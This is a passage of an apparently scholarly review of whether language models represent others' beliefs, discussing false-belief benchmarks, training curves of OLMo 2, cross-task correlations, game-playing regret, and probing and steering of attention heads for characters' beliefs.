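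If a model acquires a single ability to represent beliefs, its performance on all these passages should improve together. OLMo 2 is a good model for testing this because its developers published its training text and saved copies from many points in training. Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, found none of the 192 passages in that text, although the text may well contain other stories of the same type. The 7-billion-parameter version scored over 80% on a grammar test within 25 billion tokens of training, but it needed at least 300 billion to score consistently above chance on the false-belief task.

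As training went on, accuracy on true-belief passages, in which the character saw the move, and accuracy on false-belief passages moved in opposite directions. By the end of pretraining, the stage in which a model only predicts text, the four sizes of OLMo 2 had these accuracies:

| Parameters | False belief, action verb | True belief, action verb | False belief, "thinks" | True belief, "thinks" |
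|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25.0% | 77.1% | 29.2% | 75.0% |
| 7 billion | 4.2% | 100% | 56.2% | 68.8% |
| 13 billion | 54.2% | 89.6% | 93.8% | 18.8% |
| 32 billion | 83.3% | 75.0% | 97.9% | 35.4% |

Anyone who tested the 13-billion-parameter model only on false beliefs, where it scored 93.8%, would badly overestimate it. The right answer in a false-belief passage is always the original location, and after "thinks" the model chose that location 81% of the time even when the character had watched the move and the answer was therefore wrong.

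Kouwenhoven and colleagues conclude that scale helps with false beliefs and hurts with true ones. This describes the scores correctly but combines two changes. Larger models respond more to what the character saw, and they also acquire a strong tendency to treat anything a character "thinks" as false. One can separate these changes by measuring how much more often a model chooses the original location when the character missed the move than when the character saw it. A model that ignores what the character saw scores zero, however strongly it prefers one location. With action verbs, the differences for the four model sizes are 2, 4, 44 and 58 percentage points. With "thinks", they are 4, 25, 13 and 33, but the larger models choose the original location so often that they have less room to show a difference. People's 82.7% accuracy corresponds to a difference of roughly 65 points.

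A steering experiment supports the second part of this. Kouwenhoven and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions, and calculated the difference in its activations between passages with "thinks" and the same passages with action verbs. They then added that difference while the model read action-verb passages from a scenario they had left out of the calculation. The model's accuracy rose on false beliefs and fell on true ones. Subtracting the difference from true-belief passages with "thinks" raised accuracy. Adding this difference therefore pushes the answer towards the original location whether or not that is correct, which a representation of David's belief should not do.

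*Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) used the same passages to compare OLMo 2 with an older family, Pythia. The Pythia models, trained on 299 billion tokens, stayed at about chance even with 12 billion parameters. The smallest OLMo 2 model did little better, despite being trained on 4 trillion tokens. Only the OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, trained on 3.9 and 5 trillion tokens respectively, improved towards the end of the first stage of pretraining.

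These figures are hard to reconcile with a simple version of the compression argument. The smallest OLMo 2 model had about 4,000 tokens of training text per parameter, whereas the 13-billion-parameter model had about 385. The smallest model was therefore under far more pressure to compress, yet it learned far less about beliefs. A model evidently needs enough capacity to build the mechanism before it can reuse it.

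The 13-billion-parameter model's sensitivity to the difference between "thinks" and action verbs also appeared late, near the end of the first stage. Its accuracy suddenly dropped on true-belief passages with "thinks" and rose on false-belief passages with action verbs. In both cases, the model chose the original location more often. A general shift towards that location would explain much of the apparent improvement in understanding false beliefs, but not all of it, because the model still did well on true-belief passages with action verbs.

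Rivière and colleagues then asked about Marta instead of David. Marta moved the wine herself, so she knows it is in the fridge whether or not David saw the move. When the last sentence said what Marta "thinks", the 13-billion-parameter model still rated the garage more likely than the fridge. It also rated the garage more likely when David had missed the move than when he had seen it, so whatever it had learned about David's ignorance also affected its predictions about Marta. The researchers estimate that the word "thinks" multiplied the odds of the wrong answer by about nine, and that David's ignorance multiplied them by about two and a half.

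The model had mixed results on plain questions about the story. It learned to answer where the object was at the start and at the end before it improved on false beliefs, as one would expect if belief tracking builds on a record of events. It could also identify who had moved the object. But when asked who had first put the object in its original place, it tended to answer with the person who moved it later, and rewording the questions did not help. So the model could often answer that David thinks the wine is in the garage while failing to identify David as the person who put it there, which is why he thinks so.

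These curves look more like several abilities forming than one. The models learn grammar first, then learn to track locations. Much later, they become sensitive to what a character saw and begin to associate "thinks" with error, which helps on some passages and hurts on others. Further training of the 13-billion-parameter model improved its answers about false beliefs with action verbs but did not fix the problem with "thinks". The larger models could still represent belief somewhere, because a crude association can spoil the output of a good mechanism. But given these results, a rising score on the false-belief task, even over trillions of tokens, is poor evidence that such a representation is forming.

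## Does skill at one social task carry over to others?

If a model reuses representations of mental states, getting better at one kind of social task should help it with others. Once it has inferred what a character in a story knows, it should also use that inference to answer later questions. Models that do well on one kind of social test do tend to do well on others, but there are simpler explanations than shared representations. Within a single story, models often fail to use information they appear to have inferred.

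### Jam or ice cream?

In work first published in 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski gave language models the unexpected contents task, another standard test for children. In one story, a container holds ice cream but its label says "jam". Anna, who has never seen the container before, reads the label and is delighted to have found it. The model has to complete "She loves eating", and the correct answer is "jam" because Anna thinks she has found jam. GPT-4 got about 90% of such stories right, and Kosinski suggested that theory of mind may have emerged in language models.

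Tomer Ullman then changed a few details. In one version the container is transparent, so Anna can see the ice cream and the right answer is "ice cream". GPT-3.5 gave the label a probability of 95%. Natalie Shapira and colleagues tested more stories with this change, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each got only 18.8% of them right. Guessing between the two possible answers would have scored about 50%, so the models were reliably choosing the label. *ToMBench* (2024) connects such failures with "Clever Hans", a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to people's unintended cues. Melanie Sclar and colleagues built a separate tracker of each character's beliefs to help models answer, and *FANToM* (2023) lists their method among several that improved scores.

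In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) looked for the step where the models go wrong. They took 14 stories with transparent containers, spelled out one missing inference at a time, and ran each version 20 times.

| What the story says | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 20.4% |
| The container is transparent and anyone can see inside it | 20.4% |
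| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 40.4% |
| She looks at the container and recognizes what the label says | 27.1% |
| She looks at the container and visualizes what is inside | 55.7% |
| She looks at the container and recognizes what is inside | 89.6% |

Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 often failed to make the common-sense inference that someone who looks at a transparent container recognizes its contents. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) attributes many of these errors to gaps in the models' knowledge of the world rather than a failure to represent beliefs, since a model that learned only from text has never seen a transparent bag. But telling GPT-4 that anyone could see inside the container made no difference. Working out what people know from what they can see is also part of theory of mind, and it has its own rows in the ATOMS table. If the story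 states that Anna recognizes the ice cream, the model doesn't have to make that inference. The result is good evidence that GPT-4 could do more than pick the label, but much weaker evidence that it could work out Anna's belief for itself.

### Newer models on altered stories

In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) repeated a set of tests on which most models in 2023 had done worse than children aged seven to ten. They tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini, which can all reason at length before answering. These models got almost everything right, and GPT-5 made only one partial mistake.

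Ullman's stories are public, so newer models may have been trained on them. De Haan and colleagues therefore wrote new stories that use the same kinds of change. The models got most of these right too, but every model failed on two of the changes. One was the transparent container. In the other, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves the room, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. When Adu comes back, the flower is in plain view. Claude classified this as "a classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest.

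De Haan and colleagues suggest that both changes are hard because a reader has to picture the scene. A simpler explanation is that the stories follow the usual script so closely that the models give the usual answer, and Claude's comment fits this explanation well. But only four questions involved these two changes, so the result could depend on their wording. Over all 14 questions, Claude earned 71% of the available points when it reasoned first and 50% when it did not. De Haan and colleagues take the improvement to mean that reasoning helps a model find answers it was already capable of finding, without giving it a new kind of theory of mind.

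The results they took from Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues (2025) are stronger evidence that success depends on the form of a test. One of Kim's tests uses reworded Sally-Anne stories in which the character sometimes has a false belief and sometimes a true one.

| Model | False belief | True belief | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.0% | 59.5% | 68.3% |
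| o1-preview | 100% | 36.0% | 68.0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5% | 38.5% | 64.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |

Raising o3-mini's effort setting, which controls how much it reasons before answering, increased its false-belief score from 62.5% to 99.5%. But its true-belief score fell just as much, so its average did not improve. The extra reasoning apparently only made it more likely to answer that a character was wrong. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found a similar trade-off when the word "thinks" appeared in a story. More reasoning does not always have this effect. At higher effort, the related model o1 gained 12 points on true beliefs and lost almost nothing on false ones.

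Scores also vary widely from test to test. Llama 3.3 scored 96.4% on BigToM, which has short stories about one character and a key action, but 0% on FANToM, which has conversations that some characters partly miss. At high effort, o3-mini scored 97.2% on BigToM and 1.9% on FANToM. Some of this gap comes from the scoring, because FANToM gives credit only if a model answers every question about a conversation correctly. A model with an independent 80% chance of answering each of ten questions correctly would get all ten right only about 11% of the time. But strict scoring is reasonable, because a model with a proper record of who heard what should get all the questions about a conversation right.

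The models in that comparison are old by late 2026, but newer ones still make many mistakes on newly written tests. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) tests higher-order theory of mind with 1,800 questions. GPT-6 Sol scored 59.4% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59.1% when they reasoned step by step without their extended thinking mode. The HOPTRACE method raised both scores to about 71%.

Memorization cannot explain all of this, since newer models handle most unfamiliar changes to the stories. A loose template that always gives the object's original location as the answer explains more. A model that relied on this template would pass new false-belief stories but fail when the character watches the object being moved or can see it on returning.

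### Forty-eight models and 38 datasets

If a model has only learned a template for false-belief stories, the template should not help it understand irony. Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore examined whether models that are good at theory of mind are also good at pragmatic reasoning. They tested 48 open-weight models from seven families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 22 theory-of-mind datasets and 16 pragmatics datasets. The theory-of-mind datasets cover false beliefs, emotions, social gaffes and people's motives. In one of them, the model reads a description of moving triangles and must explain why they act as they do. The pragmatics datasets cover ten phenomena, including irony, metaphor, indirect requests and implicature.

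All the questions are multiple choice. Tsvilodub and colleagues calculated the probability each model assigned to the words of each option, averaged over the option's length, and counted the most probable option as the model's answer, rather than having the model write one.

Across the 48 models, average scores on theory of mind and on pragmatics had a correlation of 0.68, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The functional integration hypothesis predicts this, but general ability could also explain it, since larger and better-trained models are better at most things. If general ability had a correlation of 0.82 with each set of scores, and the two skills shared nothing else, the correlation between them would still be about 0.82 × 0.82 = 0.67.

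The 48 models are also not independent of one another. Fourteen are versions of Qwen2.5, and many are pairs of a base model and the same model after further training. Models in a family tend to have similar training text and designs, so they are likely to have similar strengths. In the worst case, each of the seven families would count as one observation, and a correlation would have to exceed 0.75 to be statistically significant by the usual standard. The effective number of observations is somewhere between seven and 48, so the probability of a chance result that Tsvilodub and colleagues give, about one in eight million, is too low.

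Tsvilodub and colleagues next fitted a regression that predicts a model's score on a dataset from the model's family, its size, whether it had further training, the format of the questions, and the domain (theory of mind or pragmatics). Size and further training both helped predict the score. Domain had an estimated effect of −0.03, with a 95% interval from −0.74 to 0.67. They take this to support integration, because knowing a task's domain does not help predict the score.

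That interval is too wide to support much. Regressions of this kind normally work in log-odds:

log-odds = log(*p* / (1 − *p*))

where *p* is the expected score. If a model scored 60% on a typical dataset in one domain, the interval would allow anything from about 42% to 75% on a comparable dataset in the other. Testing more models would do little to narrow this, because the uncertainty comes mainly from comparing just 22 datasets with 16.

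Even an estimate of exactly zero would not show whether skill carries over. If half the models scored 80% on theory of mind and 60% on pragmatics, and the other half did the reverse, the two domains would be equally hard on average, so domain would have no effect in the regression. Yet the models that did better on one domain would do worse on the other. Detecting this requires a term that lets the difference between domains vary by model. The regression had no such term, and a version with all the interactions did not converge.

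Tsvilodub and colleagues compared two ways of predicting a model's pragmatics scores. Both used the model's size and type of training, but one added its theory-of-mind score and the other added its average score on two language tests, BLiMP and SNLI. BLiMP tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to an ungrammatical one, and SNLI tests whether it can classify one sentence as following from another, contradicting it, or doing neither. Theory-of-mind scores gave clearly better predictions on data left out of the fit.

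This is the most informative part of the behavioural study because it addresses general ability directly, but BLiMP and SNLI are a weak control. Models learn most grammar early, as the training curves for OLMo 2 show, and a test that most models pass cannot explain much of the variation among them. An average over 22 datasets also contains less noise than an average over two, so it tends to predict better whatever it measures. And most of the theory-of-mind and pragmatics questions involve reading about a situation and choosing among answers, while BLiMP only compares single sentences. A fairer control would use many reading-comprehension datasets about bridges, weather and machines. Researchers could then check whether adding theory-of-mind scores improves a prediction that already includes the control scores.

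Tsvilodub and colleagues also found signs that theory of mind is not uniform in these models. They tried all 128 combinations of the seven ATOMS categories as additional predictors of theory-of-mind scores. The best combination left out beliefs and knowledge, and percepts seemed to improve prediction most. Beliefs may have dropped out because most of the datasets involve them, so the label distinguishes few datasets from the rest. The ranking of categories is fragile because it rests on only 22 datasets and some labels the researchers made themselves, but it suggests that one overall score hides differences between kinds of task.

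### Correlations in people

Katherine Rice Warnell and Elizabeth Redcay found in 2019 that scores on different theory-of-mind tests correlate only weakly with each other, in both children and adults. This makes people an awkward comparison for this kind of evidence, because if a shared ability required strong correlations, people would seem not to have one.

Perhaps people really do have several loosely connected abilities. But noisy tests can also hide a strong connection. A standard formula in psychology relates the correlation that researchers observe to the one between the underlying abilities:

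observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test A × reliability of test B)

If the true correlation were 0.8 and both tests had a reliability of 0.5, researchers would observe a correlation of only 0.4. In addition, most adults pass simple false-belief tasks, which leaves little variation for another test to correlate with.

Language models differ from each other far more than adults do. The largest model in the behavioural study had 144 times as many parameters as the smallest. Comparing such models is more like comparing toddlers with teenagers. Shoe size and vocabulary are strongly correlated across those ages because both increase as children grow up, not because they share a mechanism. The higher correlation in models is therefore not evidence that their social abilities are more unified than ours.

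A better test would compare models of similar size and general ability, and check whether those that are unusually good at irony are also unusually good at false beliefs. A high correlation would then be more convincing, though still only modest evidence of shared mechanisms. A low one would be poor evidence against them, because the correlations are weak even in people, who presumably use what they know about minds in more than one task. Checking whether one model is consistent about one story avoids much of this difficulty.

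### Knowing that Mary doesn't know

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) uses 1,147 two-sentence stories to test whether skill at one social task carries over to others. In one story, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. Models answer three questions about each story. Here, the questions are whether Mary is aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the chips or report the mould, and, if she paid, whether that was reasonable. The correct answers are that she is unaware of the mould, because she can't see through the can, that she will pay, and that paying is reasonable. Models added to the results later include GPT-5.

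| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 97.8% | 58.2% | 10.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

Every question has two options, so guessing would be right about half the time. GPT-5 almost always said that Mary did not know about the mould, but it did worse than guessing when it judged whether she had acted reasonably. Gu and colleagues note that people are more consistent across the three questions.

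The gap probably exaggerates the failure. The main character is unaware of the problem in every story, so a model that always answered "no" to the awareness question would score 100%. Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters scored 91.8% on awareness but only 22.1% on behaviour, while the version with 3 billion scored 62.1% on awareness. It seems more likely that the smaller model favoured "no" than that it tracked what Mary knows better than the larger one. Adding stories in which Mary notices the mould would expose this bias. The judgment question is also ambiguous, because a model might call the purchase unreasonable simply because nobody should buy mouldy food, whatever Mary knows.

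Neither problem explains the poor scores on behaviour, where models often predicted that Mary would report mould she could not see. Gu and colleagues then put the awareness question and the model's own answer into the prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 67.0% to 96.9% on behaviour and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judgment. GPT-4o improved from 49.5% to 82.8% on behaviour but reached only 42.2% on judgment. Telling the models to think step by step helped much less. In one example with that instruction, Emily carries a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden in it. GPT-4o reasoned at length about the snake's danger and concluded that her neighbour would call animal control.

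So when the text stated that someone was unaware of something, these models could often use that fact, but they did not reliably infer it and use it on their own. A model may represent Mary's ignorance but use that representation only when the question is about awareness, which is less reuse than a social world model requires.

In a related test, *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) had models list what every character in a story believes, including beliefs about other characters' beliefs. Suppose Bob misses Alice moving a ball from a box to a basket. A model may correctly say that Bob will look in the box, yet also say that Bob thinks Alice believes the ball is in the basket, which can't be right because Bob doesn't know the ball has moved. The best score for listing beliefs was 61.6% on a measure that penalizes both missing and incorrect entries. The models had more trouble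 deciding which character knew a fact than finding the facts in the story. But the reference lists came mostly from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and GPT-5 judged the matches, so a low score may partly reflect disagreement about which beliefs are worth listing.

### Predicting a player and beating one

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that most theory-of-mind tests for language models are broken because they measure only the ability to predict what others will do, which they call literal theory of mind. They contrast it with functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to another agent. To measure the latter, they use regret, which is the reward a player misses by not playing as well as possible:

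regret = Σ (*r*\*ₜ − *r*ₜ)

Here *r*ₜ is the player's reward in round *t*, *r*\*ₜ is the reward that the best strategy against this opponent would earn, and the sum runs over all rounds.

The simplest experiment was 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that always makes the same move. A win is worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The best strategy earns about 1 point a round and random play earns about 0, so random play has a regret, or shortfall from the best strategy, of about 1 point per round. Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters predicted the opponent's move correctly 96.8% of the time, but its regret was 0.97, almost the same as random play's. If it had acted on its predictions, its regret would have been 0.05.

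Prompting did not close the gap. Even when Riemer and colleagues told the newer Llama 3 the opponent's next move, its regret was 0.24 per round. A simple learning program with no language model did much better, at 0.08. A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 showed the opposite pattern. Its regret against the repetitive opponent was only 0.07, yet it predicted the opponent's moves correctly 63.7% of the time. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) discusses such mismatches as a "knowing-doing gap".

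The simple program's success is also a reason not to read too much into these games, since it picked up the opponent's habit from earlier rounds and has no notion of minds. Riemer and colleagues accept this, because their definition of functional theory of mind does not require a representation of mental states. How well a model plays doesn't show whether it has such representations. The games do show that Llama 2 failed to use information that it could evidently produce when asked for a prediction.

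Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) compared models with people in two games in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*. In the inspection game, the player is an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employer was an algorithm that adapted to what the player seemed to expect. GPT-5 earned about as much as people did. The second game was a disguised version of rock, paper, scissors against opponents that reasoned to different depths. GPT-5 adjusted its own depth of reasoning and outperformed people.

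Sohail and colleagues also had the other models predict the opponent's move before choosing their own. In the inspection game, this raised GPT-4.1's average payoff from 18.5 to 27.8 and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 14.2 to 22.4. They attribute the gains to better reasoning about the opponent, which is plausible for GPT-4.1 because its predictions were better than chance. Gemini's predictions were worse than chance, so its gain must have come from something else. It may have come from varying its moves more, since groups that switched more often between working and shirking generally earned more.

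Other recent results depend heavily on the task. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tests whether models can plan actions that make others believe things. On its false-belief tasks, GPT-5 scored about 25 percentage points above people and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 21 points below them. *EnactToM* (2026) tests agents that act in a simulated environment. Seven frontier models averaged 45% on questions about beliefs in its hard tasks, but none completed any of these tasks reliably over three attempts. The model that did best on the belief questions, a version of Gemini Pro, scored 63.3% on them and 6.7% on the tasks themselves. A model can understand the other agents well and still fail such a task because it plans badly. Running the same tasks with every agent fully informed would help separate poor planning from poor understanding of others.

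### Predicting real people

Jiang and Wang argue that tests also leave out whether a model can predict how a real person will respond to an action the system chooses, which matters to anyone who relies on the model. They reviewed 113 works and classified the main evaluation in 106 of them. Forty measured whether a system achieved its goal, 32 measured predictions of what followed actions in recorded data, and 25 measured judgments about what someone currently thinks or feels. Only nine measured how people responded to an action that the system or the experimenters had selected. Two of those nine also compared the responses with an explicit forecast. One was about an educational game and the other about trust in robots, and neither involved a language model.

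Jiang and Wang also checked every experiment in 25 works on language models and found none that did this. For instance, *DialToM* (2026) tests whether models can use a speaker's mental state to forecast how a conversation continues, but the conversations are recordings. In recorded negotiations, people may make concessions because they already expect to agree. A model could learn that agreement tends to follow concessions without learning whether a concession would help in a negotiation that is going badly. The usual notation for this difference is

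*P*(*Y* | *h*, *a*) versus *P*(*Y* | *h*, do(*a*))

where *Y* is the response, *h* the conversation so far and *a* the move. The expression on the left describes what follows when people happen to make the move, and the one on the right what follows when the system makes it regardless.

A proposed experiment would test whether a model can predict how a particular person will respond to different messages in a negotiation. At a chosen point, the model would forecast how likely the person is to accept after each of two prepared messages, one conceding an item and the other repeating the system's offer with a reason. The system would then send one of the two at random. The forecasts would have to be more accurate than those of a model that sees only the conversation, to show that knowing the message helps. They would also have to be more accurate than forecasts based on the average acceptance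 rate for each message, because otherwise the model might be relying only on the fact that concessions usually work, and not on anything about this person. Even then, accurate forecasts might not lead to good decisions. In the study of the educational game, a model that was better at predicting learners' behaviour led to a less effective teaching strategy.

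## Can beliefs be read from a model's activations and changed there?

GPT-5's uneven answers about Mary and her mouldy Pringles do not show whether the model represents her ignorance in a form it could reuse for other questions. Researchers can look for such a representation in models whose parameters are public.

Much of this work builds on Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), who looked for representations of story characters' beliefs in Mistral-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat, two models with about 7 billion parameters each.

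### Noor and the swapped milk

In one story used by Zhu and colleagues, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker then replaces the oat milk with almond milk. In one version Noor sees the swap, and in the other she does not. Zhu and colleagues followed each version with a statement about the pitcher. They labelled each pairing of story and statement twice, once for whether the statement is true and once for whether Noor believes it.

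| Does Noor see the swap? | Statement | Is it true? | Does Noor believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | The pitcher contains almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | The pitcher contains oat milk | No | No |
| No | The pitcher contains almond milk | Yes | No |
| No | The pitcher contains oat milk | No | Yes |

For each combination, they recorded the output of every attention head at the last token. They then trained a separate probe on each head, using logistic regression:

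*ŷ* = σ(*xW* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*z*))

Here *x* is the list of numbers that the head outputs, and *W* contains a weight for each. The probe multiplies each number by its weight, then adds up the results and a constant *b*. The function σ turns the total into a probability. One set of probes was trained to predict whether the statement is true, and another to predict whether the character believes it. Training the probes did not change the language model.

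In Mistral, many attention heads outside the first few layers encoded whether the statement is true. The best head gave 97.8% accuracy, averaged over 100 random splits of the data. For the character's belief, most heads did no better than guessing, but a small group in the middle layers reached over 80% on the validation data. The best head averaged 78.3% over 100 splits. The ten best heads were all in the same layer.

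*Agentic Large Language Models* takes this to mean that the models can recognize that someone else's belief differs from their own. This interpretation goes well beyond what the probes show.

### Belief or story cues?

The probes could not get this result by detecting only a phrase such as "does not see". Each version of the story is paired with each statement, so a probe that detected only the phrase, or only whether the statement is true, would be right half the time.

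The two facts together do settle the answer, however. Noor believes a statement if either she saw the swap or the statement is false, but not both. A linear probe with access to both facts, but to nothing that combines them, could still get three rows of the table right, for instance by answering "no" only when Noor missed the swap and the statement is true. That would give 75% accuracy, not far below 78.3%. This rule would be right about every story in which Noor missed the swap, but only half of those in which she saw it. The best head probably did better than this rule, since its accuracy was fairly even, at 80.7% on true beliefs and 76.2% on false ones.

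So some heads probably do carry a combination of the two facts. But models may form such combinations for no particular purpose. An online post, *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, looks at "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two things is true. Its author gave Llama-2-13B sentences about cities, each beginning with "Alice:" or "Bob:" and half containing "not". A linear probe could detect almost perfectly whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present, although it's hard to see what use the model would have for that. In the comments, someone who tried a similar test on another model got at most 75% accuracy. Another commenter suggested that the model computes one feature slightly differently when the other is present, and that a probe can detect the difference.

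Any system that works out what Noor believes has to combine what she saw with what is in the pitcher, so we would expect to find this combination in a model that represents her belief. But finding it is only weak evidence of such a representation if models also combine "Alice" and "not".

Zhu and colleagues also trained probes to identify which of the four rows a case belonged to. The probe on the best head was 79.0% accurate, compared with 25% for guessing. This test is in one respect easier than probing for the belief itself, because each row is a different pairing of the two facts. A probe can identify the row from those facts separately, even if nothing in the activations combines them into Noor's belief.

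### Size, tuning and wording

Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, repeated the search in 12 models from the Llama-2 and Pythia families, this time with probes on the residual stream. Even in the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, a probe predicted with 95% accuracy whether the statement was true. Such a small model is unlikely to track the events of a story. Something always changes in these stories, so the true statement always describes the later state, and a probe could succeed by detecting that. The wording alone may even reveal whether some statements are true, such as one that a coral formation is damaged. Zhu and colleagues call this label the model's own belief, but a probe could predict it from these simpler cues.

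The character's belief was harder to decode, with accuracy reaching around 80% in Llama-2-13B but only about 60% in Pythia-12B. Bortoletto and colleagues attribute the gap to Llama-2's training on nearly seven times as much text. The lower accuracy in Pythia-12B fits Rivière and colleagues' finding that Pythia models perform at about chance on false-belief passages.

Further training to follow instructions and hold conversations also raised the best accuracy, especially in smaller models. The gain was 20 percentage points in the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, 11 in the 13-billion version and 5 in the 70-billion version.

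Larger models have longer activation vectors, so a probe has more weights and can more easily fit accidental patterns. Bortoletto and colleagues therefore trained probes on randomly shuffled labels, and those probes did no better than chance. They also compressed the activations to far fewer dimensions before training, and the probes kept most of their accuracy. These controls are good evidence that the probes found a real pattern in the activations, but that pattern could still be a combination of story cues.

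In the early layers, probes for the character's belief scored below chance, though even a probe on pure noise should score about at chance. Bortoletto and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, and the design of the data may explain how. "The pitcher contains almond milk" has opposite labels in the two versions of Noor's story. If one version is in the training data and the other in the test data, a probe that has memorized the sentence's label from the first will get the second wrong.

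They then varied the prompt in four ways:

| Change to the prompt | Effect on decoding the character's belief |
|---|---|
| State what the character believed at first | Accuracy rose |
| Put ten random tokens before the statement | Accuracy generally fell |
| Specify that the statement is about the end of the story | Accuracy generally fell |
| Add an unrelated statement from another story | Accuracy fell in all the models |

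Specifying the time should have helped, because Noor's belief at the start of the story may differ from her belief at the end. None of these changes affects what Noor believes, so a robust representation of her belief should survive them. Accuracy in decoding whether the statement was true stayed at about 95% or higher throughout. The unrelated statement is a less fair test than the others, because the activations at the last token must then carry information about two statements.

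### Changing the belief

To check whether the models use what the probes decode, Zhu and colleagues steered them with inference-time intervention, a method from earlier work on making models more truthful. For each token of the answer, they changed the output of selected heads:

new output = old output + *α* × *s* × *θ*

The direction *θ* comes from a probe's weights, so moving along it raises the probe's score for one label. The number *s* is the standard deviation of the head's activations along that direction, and *α* sets the strength of the shift. In Mistral, the intervention changed the 16 heads with the most accurate probes.

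They then asked the model what the character believes and gave it two options. Without steering, Mistral usually answered with what was actually true, even when the character had missed the change. The last column below is the share of stories for which it answered both versions correctly.

| Direction added in Mistral-7B | True belief | False belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 33% | 31% |
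| Random | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Towards "the character believes it" | 96% | 30% | 29% |
| Away from "it is true" | 84% | 49% | 41% |
| Towards "the character believes it and it is false" | 85% | 66% | 58% |

Steering along the last direction doubled accuracy on false beliefs, while random directions of the same kind had almost no effect. Mistral's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, barely changed (57.5% before steering and 57.7% after), so the steering did not simply disrupt the model.

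The steering evidently made Mistral's answers depend more on what the character saw. Simply pushing the answers towards the original state of affairs would not explain why Mistral got both versions right for so many more stories.

It is less clear what the direction represents. It comes from the four-row probe, so it may represent only that the character missed something and the statement is out of date. The direction that should correspond most closely to the character's belief had no useful effect. Zhu and colleagues suggest that strong signals about what is true may have overpowered it. Alternatively, the model may make little use of that direction.

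The scoring also somewhat inflated the gain from steering. Zhu and colleagues list answers that steering corrected. In three of the first eight, the unsteered model had described the character's belief correctly but gave the wrong answer letter. In one of these, it chose the letter for "crushed and unsuitable" and then wrote that Juan believes his tomatoes are ripe and perfect.

DeepSeek's results were weaker. False-belief accuracy rose from 47% to 74% and true-belief accuracy fell from 73% to 63%, but the share of stories it answered correctly in both versions rose only from 37% to 38%.

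### Does the same direction work on other questions?

The most direct test of reuse applied directions found with one type of question to two other types. The first type describes what a character saw and asks what the character believes. The second asks what the character will do. The third leaves out whether the character saw the change, describes what the character does next, and asks what the character must believe. For example, if Noor served the milk, she presumably thought it was still oat milk.

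| Model and question | True belief | False belief | Both right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, what will the character do? | 92% → 90% | 30% → 40% | 26% → 33% | 4% → 3% |
| Mistral, what does the action reveal? | 91% → 73% | 22% → 38% | 16% → 22% | 3% → 11% |
| DeepSeek, what will the character do? | 77% → 75% | 48% → 57% | 31% → 37% | 6% → 5% |
| DeepSeek, what does the action reveal? | 64% → 57% | 50% → 57% | 29% → 28% | 15% → 14% |

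The last column follows from the other three. On questions about what the character will do, both models improved a little. In Mistral, the borrowed direction worked about as well as one found on those questions, which raised false-belief accuracy to 41%. On questions about what an action reveals, accuracy rose on false beliefs but fell on true beliefs. Mistral got both versions right for more stories, but it also got both wrong for more. Some of the lost answers may have been unusable rather than wrong, since Zhu and colleagues say that steering produced more unusable answers. Even so, this looks more like a shift towards one answer than a better grasp of anyone's belief.

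These are better described as three questions within one task, although the classification depends on what the comparison is for. They use the same stories, the same pairs of options and the same rule that a false belief always matches the original state, so a model with a general tendency to favour the original state would do so in all three. In Whiten's terms they are different tasks, because asking what Noor will do adds a new answer and inferring her belief from an action adds a new cue. Reuse across the three questions is necessary for a social world model, but it is much narrower than reuse between, say, false beliefs and irony.

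A further test used ToMi, a separate set of stories that read more like logs of events. In one, Evelyn leaves the cellar and Owen then moves a belt from the bathtub to an envelope. Directions from the original stories raised Mistral's false-belief accuracy on ToMi from 63.8% to 71.0%, while random directions gave 63.3%. Heads that worked well on one set of stories tended to work well on the other (correlation 0.86).

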